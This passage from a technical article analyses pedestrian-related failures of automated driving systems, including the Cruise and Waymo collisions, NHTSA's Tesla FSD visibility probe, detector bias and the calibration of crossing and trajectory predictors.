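It is much easier to tell which part failed in this case. If the car had identified the point of impact correctly, the same response rules would have kept it where it was. Cruise told the regulator that a car running its updated software would have remained stationary in these circumstances.

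That update became a recall of 950 vehicles, and it addressed only what the car does after a collision. NHTSA had opened an investigation into a wider question, whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) closed that investigation after Cruise had ceased operations. NHTSA counted five collisions with pedestrians and noted that the car took avoiding action in each. If the San Francisco crash was one of the five, as seems likely, the avoiding action slowed the car by half a mile per hour in that crash. NHTSA made no finding on whether the ADS should have anticipated the danger.

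### Whose behaviour the counterfactual changes

The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes the Nissan launching the woman into the path of Cruise's car. It notes that the police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault", although they cited the woman too. Koopman quotes the report's conclusion that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan's driver.

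This is also a counterfactual, and it is true. It changes the behaviour of the Nissan's driver, which helps to decide who was to blame for starting the sequence. Koopman changes the behaviour of Cruise's car, and an engineer needs to know what difference that would have made. The two accounts conflict only when the first is used to answer the engineer's question. Cruise used it that way when it announced the reports and said that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding about braking.

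The morning after the crash, Cruise's chief executive suggested simulating what the company's car would have done in the Nissan's position. A colleague suspected that it would have stopped before hitting the pedestrian. That may well be right, since the ADS had been tracking her for more than half a minute. But such a simulation replaces only the Nissan's driver and doesn't examine any of the errors Cruise's own car made.

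Koopman's account is more useful for deciding which part failed, but it is limited because Koopman worked from the same redacted reports and had to assume that the hidden passages do not contradict the visible ones. Quinn Emanuel expressly left the safety of Cruise's vehicles to people with engineering expertise.

### Santa Monica: a child behind a queue of cars

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings, which draw on video from the car and a school security camera.

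The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, heading north. In the southbound lane, five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign. The girl got out on the kerb side of the fifth vehicle, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

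The NTSB has not published the car's speed at impact. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo also says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, a claim quoted in School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*.

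Waymo's figures are at least plausible together. Braking at 7 m/s², a car takes 3.6 m to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph and 1.3 m to slow to 14 mph. The human driver in the comparison therefore started braking 2.3 m later, or 0.3 s later at 17 mph, which is quick for a human. If the car's delay was 0.5 s, a driver with the more typical delay of 1.5 s would have reached her before starting to brake.

But the comparison appears to start the human driver at 17 mph too, so it tests only how fast the car responded once the girl was visible. An attentive parent driving past a school at drop-off time might have been going more slowly. Like Cruise's proposed simulation, the comparison replaces one driver with another, which doesn't show which part of the stack, if any, failed.

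If Waymo is right about the moment of detection, there was no perception error to correct in Santa Monica. The predictor had no track of the girl until she came out from behind the Suburban, roughly a second before impact, so a better forecast of the pedestrians in view could not have included her. Before that, the ADS could only have allowed for the possibility of a child it had not detected. In San Francisco, by contrast, the woman was visible for most of the sequence, and the ADS did not anticipate the danger she was in.

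### Was 17 mph too fast?

On Waymo's figures, the car came within half a metre of avoiding the girl, which is the distance it would need to stop from 6 mph when braking at 7 m/s². If it had been doing 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped about 0.8 m short of her. She had also come from the car's left and nearly crossed in front of it, so any extra time might have let her get clear.

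According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was well under the limit where it hit her, but 2 mph above the limit in the zone it had just left. It could have gained that 2 mph through ordinary acceleration after leaving the slower zone, so the published figures do not show whether it broke the lower limit.

The car needed another half a metre to stop, so almost any improvement would have changed the outcome, including braking a tenth of a second earlier or slightly harder. The counterfactual test picks out all of these changes but cannot rank them, so it does not show that the speed limit sign was in the wrong place or that 15 mph is the right speed. Even 15 mph would be too fast if a child appeared closer to the car. On Waymo's figures and a 0.5 s delay, the girl appeared about 7 m ahead. Had she appeared at 5 m,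 the car would have needed to be travelling at about 12 mph to stop in time.

It is more useful to ask what the planner had reason to expect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during drop-off hours. The investigation concerns whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings. Nobody could have predicted this particular girl, but children routinely get out of cars near schools at 8:30 in the morning.

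Billy Riggs, who directs an autonomous-vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones when many people do not, and that a faster collision would have been far more severe. At 17 mph, the car was going too fast to be sure of stopping for a child who might come out of any gap in that queue, but slowly enough for braking to make a large difference. Of the ADS's decisions that morning, the approach speed is the most worth examining.

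What the planner should have allowed for also depends on what was hiding the girl, and the accounts differ. NHTSA describes a double-parked SUV. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes that description to Waymo, but Waymo's public statement mentions only a tall SUV that had stopped. The NTSB places the Suburban in a queue at a stop sign, and its account is preferable for now because its investigators worked from video.

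The difference matters for the design of the ADS. A double-parked car outside a school suggests somebody is getting in or out, so a developer could write a rule to slow down beside one. A line of cars at a stop sign looks like normal traffic. If the girl stepped out of such a line, a rule for double-parked cars would not have covered her, and the planner would have had to slow the car beside the whole queue, based only on the place and the time of day.

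Neither investigation has a published conclusion. The NTSB's findings of 3 March 2026 are preliminary and do not determine the probable cause. In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) covered a separate NHTSA inquiry and mentioned the Santa Monica investigation, but reported no outcome for it.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of the 30 s before contact, along with the car's speed, its planned paths and the trajectories it predicted for other road users. This evidence would largely settle which part failed. The recordings should show whether the car was holding 17 mph because of the queue or was still accelerating out of its turn. NHTSA also asked how the cars detect children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

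## Finding the ways perception fails on pedestrians

Crash investigators work from a few seconds of one recording, but developers who want to find perception errors before they cause a crash have to search thousands of hours of ordinary driving, in which most errors did no harm. They need a reference to compare with the car's output. People can make one by drawing boxes on the recorded images by hand, or a slower program can produce one by processing the recording afterwards. Because the program can also use later frames, it can trace a pedestrian who has walked into plain view back to the moment she first appeared and check what the car had detected by then.

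The table lists the main errors in the order in which they can arise.

| Error | What the predictor receives | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | An empty road | No box, although the raw images or laser points contain a person |
| Late detection | A new track with almost no history | The first box comes well after the person was in view |
| Wrong class | A track labelled as something else | The label keeps changing, or disagrees with the image |
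| Wrong position or speed | A believable track in the wrong place | New detections keep falling on the same side of the expected position |
| Two people merged | One pedestrian | A very wide box, then a new track that starts beside an old one |
| Track lost during occlusion | Nothing, then a "new" pedestrian | One track ends behind an object and another starts on its far side |

Missed pedestrians are the hardest perception failures to find, because the car's list of detected objects has no entry for them. A team that keeps the list but deletes the raw images to save space will not be able to find them.

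### Thresholds and lost metres

A detector gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the stack discards boxes that score below a threshold. A low threshold keeps more real pedestrians but also more posters, reflections and bushes, and a car that brakes hard for a bush risks being hit from behind. The tracker then filters the remaining boxes, typically confirming a track only after a box has appeared in several frames, since a reflection seldom lasts that long.

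Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and gives a man in dark clothes confidence scores of 0.38, 0.46, 0.53, 0.47, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.62 in his first seven frames. If a detection requires a score of at least 0.5 and the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm a pedestrian, the dip in the fourth frame restarts the count, and the tracker confirms him in the seventh. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would confirm him in the fourth frame, 0.3 s earlier. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 but requiring only three detections within five frames would confirm him in the sixth. All three designs would pass a test that checks only whether the detector ever found him.

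A car at 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s, travels 11.2 × n/10 metres during n lost frames at 10 frames a second. In the next table, a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the car and stops in the lane. The car brakes as in the earlier examples and needs 14.5 m to stop.

| Frames lost | Distance lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | Car stops 0.5 m short |
| 1 | 1.1 m | Impact at about 7 mph |
| 3 | 3.4 m | Impact at about 14 mph |
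| 5 | 5.6 m | Impact at about 19 mph |

At 30 frames a second, each lost frame delays detection by a third as long as at 10 frames a second. The pedestrian's distance matters more than the frame rate. If the same pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car can lose 13 frames at 10 frames a second and still stop. Ranking late detections by the number of frames lost will therefore put many harmless ones at the top of the list. It makes more sense to rank them by how far the car was from the pedestrian when the tracker confirmed the detection.

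### Fog, glare and the Tesla investigation

Fog reduces contrast more the farther away an object is. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so in fog with 100 m visibility, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps about 22% of her contrast. The detector's confidence that she is there falls too, and once it drops below the threshold, the detector stops reporting her to the predictor. A car therefore also needs to monitor its own sensors, so that it can slow down or warn a driver when they degrade.

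NHTSA is investigating that check in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a person to supervise it. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 it moved the case from the preliminary phase to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

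By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This part of the evidence is about vehicles, but the same conditions probably hide pedestrians too, because they are much smaller than cars.

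Tesla began to update its degradation check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that there were more than nine, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. Any developer can run into this problem, because a search for crashes in fog will miss a recording that nobody tagged as foggy.

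In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which its sensors can detect an object and classify it in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An analyst could compare those distances with the stopping distance, which is 39 m at 45 mph under the assumptions above. NHTSA asked about software changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they had made the system miss more real hazards. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, since the human driver is the system's backup.

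The case largely excludes ordinary darkness, in which most US pedestrian deaths happen. This is because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot fix, and headlights can deal with the dark.

When NHTSA (2026) opened the engineering analysis, it estimated that 3,203,754 vehicles were covered. Tesla's answers to the July questions were due on 12 August. The case still appears to be open, but the latest evidence is weak. An AI-generated article of 5 December, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), describes the investigation as unresolved. It also reports that FSD V15, released in November, changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

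### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Researchers compare detectors by miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. Of the personal characteristics they have compared, age makes the largest difference. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that 82% of the methods it compared, including all 24 of the best performers, missed children at a higher rate than adults. The average gap was 0.04, presumably meaning 4 percentage points. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors, some built for pedestrians and some for objects in general, and found a gap of 20.14%, apparently also in percentage points. The two studies used different methods, so the gap may not have grown, but it persisted.

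Part of the cause is size. In a simple camera model, a person's height in the image is

h = f·H/Z

where H is their real height, Z their distance and f the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the detector needs a person to be 30 pixels tall. It can then detect a 1.7 m adult from 57 m away, but a 1.1 m child only from 37 m. At 25 mph both distances leave ample room to stop. At 45 mph the car would stop for the adult and hit the child at about 13 mph.

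*Bias Behind the Wheel* found that the children and the undetected pedestrians in its images both tended to have small boxes, which fits this explanation. The 2019 study suggests another cause: training images contain few children, partly because children are in school during working hours, and those who do appear run, play and bend down more than adults. A sharper camera helps with small boxes, while unfamiliar postures call for more training images of children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) shows how to separate such causes. It ran eight detectors on the ECP-DP dataset, grouped the pedestrians by pose and by how much of them was hidden, and checked whether the differences persisted among people whose boxes were the same height.

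The evidence on skin tone is more mixed. Averaged over the eight detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the miss rate was only 0.44 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people. Three of the four general detectors had significant gaps, of 2.17 to 3.9 points, but none of the four pedestrian detectors did. The average gap was 0.15 points by day and 3.16 at night. Neither was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the detectors perform equally well across skin tones at night, especially if the night-time sample was small. Six of the eight detectors also missed women significantly more often than men at night, a difference that mostly disappeared in daylight.

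It is unclear how far this holds for the newest detectors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* included two state-of-the-art general detectors, but its own comparisons concern pose and occlusion, and it takes the findings on children and darker skin from earlier work. The age gap is more likely to persist than the skin-tone gap, because children are still smaller than adults. At night, a robotaxi with lidar may do better than any of these camera-based detectors because lidar supplies its own light, though a child also reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult.

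A good overall score can hide a gap of this kind. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a hypothetical railway system that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. As long as slightly fewer than half of the people in the test have dark skin, the system meets the limit on average, even though it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. The paper concludes that a developer must prove that the system meets the limit for each group separately.

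For people with an unusual appearance, the average is even less informative. If 10 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test use wheelchairs and the detector misses all 10, the overall miss rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in a headline score. The same is true of people in bulky costumes. Developers therefore have to collect such cases deliberately and count them separately.

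### Wrong labels, positions and speeds

Even when a detector finds a wheelchair user, it may have no suitable label for them. Many detectors choose from a fixed list of labels and can classify a low outline with two large wheels as a bicycle. They might classify a person in an animal costume as an animal or an unknown object. The predictor then applies the wrong assumptions about how the person moves, as happened repeatedly in Tempe.

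Position errors often start when a pedestrian is partly hidden. A camera-based system can estimate a pedestrian's distance from the point where her feet meet the road. If a parked car hides her legs, the box the system draws around her ends at the bonnet, higher up in the image, and the estimate puts her too far away. A system that instead estimated distance from height, and assumed every pedestrian was 1.7 m tall, would place a 1.1 m child 31 m away when the child was at 20 m. Modern networks use many more clues, and lidar measures distance directly, but both can still go wrong when only a head and shoulders are visible.

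Speed is harder to measure than position. If two positions taken 0.1 s apart are each wrong by 10 cm in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 2 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. Trackers therefore smooth speed over several frames, which delays their response to sudden movements. Suppose a boy standing at the kerb dashes out at 3 m/s. After he has run for 0.2 s, a tracker that averages over the last half second estimates his speed at only 1.2 m/s, so the predictor receives a walking speed. In the logs, each new detection lies further into the road than the tracker predicted, and this one-sided error distinguishes lag from random noise.

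### Two people in one track

A detector usually proposes several boxes for each person, so a clean-up step deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. A common measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two people standing close together have boxes of equal size, each 60 cm wide and offset sideways by 20 cm, the boxes share two-thirds of their width and the overlap is 0.5. If the limit is below 0.5, the step deletes one person's box. Lidar can also merge people when a parent and child hold hands and their laser points form a single cluster.

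The error may do no harm while the two walk together, because braking for one protects both. It becomes dangerous if the child lets go and runs ahead, because the existing track may stay with the parent. The tracker then has to confirm the child as a new track, with no record of the earlier movement. At 25 mph, the car travels the 3.4 m calculated above during three frames of confirmation. Averages also hide this failure, because most pairs in a dataset never separate in front of the car.

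### The officer Waymo's car lost sight of

When a pedestrian passes behind a van, the tracker normally keeps the track for a while by extrapolating from the person's last speed, then deletes it. If it deletes the track too soon, it treats the person as a new pedestrian when they reappear, but if it waits too long, it keeps predicting positions on the road for people who have gone indoors. Extrapolation also gets less accurate with time, because after 3 s someone walking at 1.4 m/s can be about 4 m in any direction from where the car last detected them.

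Traffic can hide even a pedestrian who hardly moves, such as a police officer standing in a junction. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic with hand signals told a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which retells Waymo's filing with NHTSA, says that cross traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

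This became recall 26E087, which Waymo filed on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo began sending out the corrected software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, the date given in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. By then, cars with the uncorrected software had carried passengers for up to six months after the collision, although Waymo linked no other collision to the weakness, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

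It is unclear from the accounts of the filing which part of the software failed. The tracker may have deleted the officer's track while the officer was hidden. A 16 m lorry crossing at 10 mph blocks a line of sight for 3.6 s, and a stream of traffic can block it for much longer. Alternatively, the tracker may have kept the track while another part of the software dropped the officer's instruction. Tiền Phong's report favours the second explanation, as it says Waymo found that the ADS did not fully maintain a traffic controller's command while the person was hidden.

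A longer track memory would fix the problem only if the software had deleted the officer's track. If the instruction lapsed instead, the software needs a rule that "stop" applies until the officer cancels it. It also needs a way to end the instruction if the officer has left, or the car could wait at an empty junction indefinitely. Engineers should be able to tell which failure occurred by checking the logs to see whether the officer's track still existed when the car moved off.

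The car had detected the officer, read the signal correctly and stopped where it should. It would have passed a hand-signal test that ended at the stop line.

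## Finding the ways prediction fails on pedestrians

A predictor can be wrong about a pedestrian even when perception has tracked her perfectly. Developers look for these errors by replaying recorded drives and comparing each forecast with what the pedestrian did next. If they correct the tracks by hand first, any error that remains comes from the predictor. They don't have to label the outcome, because the recording shows it a few seconds later. But each recording shows only one outcome. If the predictor gave a pedestrian a 5% chance of stepping out and she waited, 5% may still have been too low. Developers can find out only by checking how often many similar pedestrians stepped out.

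### From half a second of video to a forecast

A crossing predictor outputs the probability that a pedestrian will cross in front of the car. It typically uses half a second of video and predicts one to two seconds ahead. The predictor in *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (Li and Müller, 2025) takes the positions of 18 body joints, the box around the pedestrian, the car's speed, a cropped image of the pedestrian, two depth maps and a map that labels the parts of the scene. Other designs add the pedestrian's gaze and gestures.

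A trajectory predictor forecasts the paths that road users will take. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested several at Waymo in *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*. These predictors use the type of every nearby road user and its position, speed and heading over the past second, along with the lanes, crosswalks and traffic lights. They forecast the next eight seconds.

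In both kinds, an encoder, usually a transformer (the type of network behind language models), condenses the inputs into a list of numbers, and further layers turn the list into a forecast. If x stands for the inputs, a crossing predictor outputs p = P(crosses | x). A trajectory predictor often outputs a weighted sum of K modes:

P(path | x) = π₁·N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K·N(μ_K, Σ_K)

Each mode is a normal distribution N with a central path μ and a spread Σ. The weights π add up to 1.

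Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss. For crossing, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the pedestrian crossed and 0 if she did not. A forecast of p = 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0 if she crosses and 0.05 if she waits. The average loss over many pedestrians is lowest when p equals the share who cross. The usual trajectory loss is the sum of two penalties on the predicted mode closest to the path she took, one for giving that mode too little weight and one for its distance from that path.

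Many researchers change the crossing loss because crossings are in the minority. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, weighted each class by the inverse of its share. With a weight α on crossings and 1 − α on the rest, the loss is lowest at

p = αq / [αq + (1 − α)(1 − q)]

where q is the true probability. About 28% of the pedestrians in PIE, the street-video dataset, cross in front of the car, so α is 0.72, and someone with a true chance of 5% should get an output of about 12%. The distortion is on the cautious side and easy to reverse, but a planner that treats the raw output as a probability will slow down too often.

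### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb ahead of a car doing 25 mph. Over the next 3 s she will wait with probability 0.95 and step out at 1.4 m/s with probability 0.05. The 0.05 is plausible. In the PIE samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba used, the pedestrian crossed in front of the car in 25 of the 692 recorded at car speeds above 30 km/h (3.6%).

| Predictor's output | What the planner receives |
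|---|---|
| Single most likely trajectory | She waits |
| Six random samples | 74% of the time, six futures in which she waits; 23% of the time, one in which she steps out; 3% of the time, two or more |
| Six most likely trajectories | Stepping out, but only if it ranks in the top six |
| Calibrated distribution | A 5% chance that she steps out, with the likely times and positions |

Nothing in the single trajectory would make the planner slow down. The forecast will be right 19 times out of 20, but it is the same for a woman who steps out once in 20 times as for one who never does.

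If a pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping out, six random samples will all miss it about three times in four, since 0.95⁶ is 0.74. When one of the six does show her stepping out, the probability seems to be one in six, more than three times too high. If the predictor draws new samples ten times a second, she steps out in only two or three of the ten forecasts, so a planner that reacts to any such sample will keep touching the brakes. The predictor would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one in which she steps out.

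Choosing the six most likely trajectories removes luck but can be worse. The woman might stand still, drift left or right along the kerb, turn round, step back or walk away. If each of these six has a probability above 0.05, stepping out comes seventh and the predictor drops it. If it then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the planner receives a forecast that she will certainly stay off the road.

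If a predicted distribution is calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 pedestrians given a 5% chance of stepping out will do so. Only a calibrated distribution lets the planner weigh a small delay against a 5% chance of a collision.

Some predictors would output none of these. A network that produces one trajectory and learns by minimising squared error will tend towards the average of the possible futures. After 3 s the woman will be either at the kerb or 4.2 m into the road. The probability-weighted average is 0.05 × 4.2 = 0.21 m into the road, so the network forecasts a position where she will almost certainly not be.

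Averaging is more dangerous when a pedestrian is already in the road and may either run on or retreat. If the two are equally likely, the average prediction has her standing still, and a planner that steers around that position on either side steers towards a place she may go. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) trains a trajectory network with squared error but uses its output only as an input to a crossing predictor. Removing the predicted path from one branch of the model lowered accuracy on the PIE dataset from 92% to 89%.

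### Why rare movements get no mode

Keeping several modes avoids averaging, but what the modes represent still depends on training. Suppose one in 10,000 pedestrians turns back into the car's path, and the predictor misses each of them by 4 m. A mode that predicted all of these turns correctly would reduce the average error by 0.0004 m. A mode that separated brisk walkers from slow ones, and reduced the error by half a metre for a tenth of all pedestrians, would reduce the average by 0.05 m. Training therefore favours the second mode, which reduces the average error over 100 times as much.

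*AMD* (2025) and *SAIL* (2026), two papers on rare trajectories, both report that predictors do well on common behaviour and worse on rare behaviour. Developers can give rare cases more weight in training, but they have to find them first. According to *AMD*, existing methods often select these cases by the predictor's own errors, and different predictors select different cases. *SAIL* argues that any single criterion, whether frequency or error, overlooks critical cases, so it also considers risk, measured as the inverse of time to collision. This measure works for vehicles following one another, but it assigns zero risk to a pedestrian standing at a kerb, because her time to collision is infinite.

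### Crosswalks and labels as shortcuts

People cross at crosswalks more than elsewhere, and a predictor should use that. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) reports that its network was three to five percentage points less accurate without the road layout, signs and signals. In one of the paper's examples, a woman walks towards a crosswalk and 80% of the network's final attention goes to these surroundings. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what drives an output, but these suggest that the crosswalk mattered more than the woman's behaviour.

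Landry and Akhloufi describe a pedestrian who stood near a zebra crossing, but not directly in front of it, and barely moved during the observation period. The predictor forecast "no cross", but after the car stopped to let other people use the crossing, the pedestrian walked into the road beside the crossing. Landry and Akhloufi suspect that the pedestrian's position caused the error. An analyst could test this by deleting the crossing from the inputs, or moving it by two metres, and rerunning the same recording. If the probability changes a lot while the pedestrian's movements stay the same, the predictor is relying on the map.

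Object classes can cause wrong predictions in the same way, as the "bicycle" label did in Tempe. Even a correct label can cover people who move very differently. Someone on an electric scooter may count as a pedestrian but travel at 5 m/s, going 3.6 m further in one second than a walker. Luo and colleagues therefore add a separate input for whether a pedestrian is riding a scooter, skateboard or something similar.

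### When the pedestrian changes her mind

In another failure that Landry and Akhloufi report, a person came out of a shop, turned and walked straight across the road. The predictor had again forecast "no cross". Poor light made the scene harder to read, but the short observation window was probably a problem too. A pedestrian who turns towards the road in the last tenth of a second of a half-second window moves only 14 cm in the new direction at walking pace. That is little more than the 10 cm position errors that perception can produce, and the rest of the window still shows her walking in her earlier direction.

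A predictor that responds faster to such a turn will also respond to noise. Rasouli and Kotseruba measured how steady crossing forecasts were by counting a pedestrian as correctly predicted only if every forecast over about two seconds was right. On PIE, this lowered the best of four models' score from 91% to 80%, and the others ended at 72% to 74%. Each pedestrian had only one outcome, so a forecast that switched between labels must have been wrong part of the time, even though some of these pedestrians may have hesitated.

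Predicting further ahead makes errors more common. When Li and colleagues asked for forecasts two to three seconds ahead instead of one to two, accuracy fell by five or six points on each dataset. The extra second gives the car more room to brake gently. With a 0.5 s delay, a car travelling at 25 mph and braking at a gentle 3 m/s² needs 26.5 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.4 s at its initial speed. If its forecasts were reliable only one second ahead, it would have to brake hard or not at all.

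### Movement that comes from the car

Most crossing predictors work on positions in the camera image, and those change when the car moves. In Landry and Akhloufi's third failure case, a pedestrian was walking along the roadside while the car turned at an intersection. The turn moved her sideways across the image, as if she were crossing, and the predictor forecast "cross".

The apparent motion caused by the car's turning can be faster than any walking speed. If a car turns at 10 degrees per second, a stationary person 15 m away seems to move sideways at 15 × 0.175 = 2.6 m/s. Tracking people in fixed ground coordinates removes this false motion, so a robotaxi should be much less affected. It must still measure its own rotation accurately, because an error of one degree per second adds a false 0.5 m/s to the measured speed of someone 30 m away.

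Rasouli and Kotseruba found that crossing predictions get much worse as the car goes faster. Their best model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks pedestrians who cross above those who don't, fell from 0.95 with the car stationary to 0.16 above 30 km/h. They point to the moving camera and to pedestrians having to negotiate with an approaching car. But much of the drop comes from crossings making up a far smaller share of the samples at higher speeds. Random guessing would have scored about 0.79 with the car stationary, when 79% of the samples were crossings, and about 0.04 above 30 km/h. The model was still well above chance at these higher speeds, but most of its alarms would have been false. These are also the speeds at which an unnecessary stop is most disruptive and a missed pedestrian is in most danger.

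### People who react to each other and to the car

Many predictors forecast each road user separately. Suppose a parent and child are at the kerb, each with a 5% chance of stepping out. If they always move together, the chance that both step out is 5%, but multiplying two separate forecasts gives 0.25%. The error becomes dangerous when the parent steps off and the child is still on the pavement. The chance that the child will step out should jump to nearly 100%, but a separate forecast may leave it at 5% until the child moves. The same weakness contributed to Cruise's failure in San Francisco, where the software did not account for a collision between two road users it was tracking.

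A joint predictor assigns probabilities to combinations, such as "both cross" or "both wait". Ten people with two options each already have 1,024 combinations, so a joint predictor has to leave most of them out and may drop a rare one that matters. It takes less computation to keep a separate output for each person but give the encoder information about everyone nearby. *EgoTraj* (2026), which predicts the path of a person wearing a camera, found that the body poses of people nearby were more useful than their bounding boxes.

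Pedestrians also respond to the car. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) analysed videos of people before and during crossing. Of the 261 people whose approach and crossing were both filmed, 224 paid attention to traffic before crossing, and 64 of those also changed their behaviour in response. A forecast of the form P(path | x) treats the pedestrian's path as independent of the car's next action. To include the pedestrian's reaction, the predictor has to estimate P(path | x, a) for each action a the car is considering.

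That creates a new risk. If pedestrians in the training data usually stopped for a car that kept going, the predictor will forecast that this one will stop too, and the planner can use that forecast as a reason not to slow down. The forecast would have been wrong for the 37 people in the same videos who crossed without paying attention.

Recorded data hides a related problem. Removing the car's motion from the inputs lowered the score of Li and colleagues' predictor by seven points on PIE, more than removing any other input. But a human drove the car in those videos. If the driver slowed down because a pedestrian was about to cross, the car's speed already reflects the driver's prediction. An ADS has no driver to supply that prediction. If it fails to predict a crossing, it keeps its speed, and the predictor treats a steady speed as evidence that nobody will cross. Exposing this loop takes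 a closed-loop test, because in a replay of recorded data the human driver has already slowed down.

### Too much confidence on unfamiliar streets

A planner can allow for an uncertain forecast if the predictor reports the uncertainty correctly. The standard check sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and compares the confidence in each bin with the share that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n)·|accuracy_m − confidence_m|

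ECE is the expected calibration error, n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m, and n is the total.

Gesnouin and colleagues tested 11 crossing predictors on datasets they had not trained on. Accuracy fell for all of them, and some did worse than a random guess based on the share of pedestrians who cross. Good calibration on familiar data did not carry over. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence after training to match held-back examples, had the lowest calibration error of six methods on familiar data, at 0.042. When they averaged networks trained on three different datasets, the error for temperature scaling doubled to 0.085, the second worst. The error for a method that represents uncertainty in the network's last layer fell from 0.070 to 0.042.

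These predictors are several years old, and newer ones score higher on the same datasets. Those higher scores don't show that the problem is gone, because comparing scores on familiar data misled researchers before.

A predictor can have a low overall calibration error and still badly misjudge the pedestrians who matter most. Suppose 1% of pedestrians step out half the time, but the predictor gives each of them a 5% chance of doing so. If its forecasts for everyone else are perfect, the overall error is at most 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045, which looks excellent. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for the rare groups they care about, such as people who have already turned back once.

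### What extra inputs add

Researchers find out what an input contributes by removing it and measuring how much worse the model predicts, a procedure called ablation. Li and colleagues did this on PIE and on JAAD, an older set of street clips. JAAD's behaviour subset contains mostly people who are crossing or about to cross, and the full set adds 2,100 who are doing neither.

| Inputs | JAAD, behaviour subset | JAAD, full | PIE |
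|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 74% | 93% | 90% |
| Without pedestrian behaviour (gaze, gestures, walking) | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| Without road context | 69% | 88% | 87% |
| Without the car's motion | 70% | 91% | 83% |
| Position in the image only | 60% | 72% | 75% |

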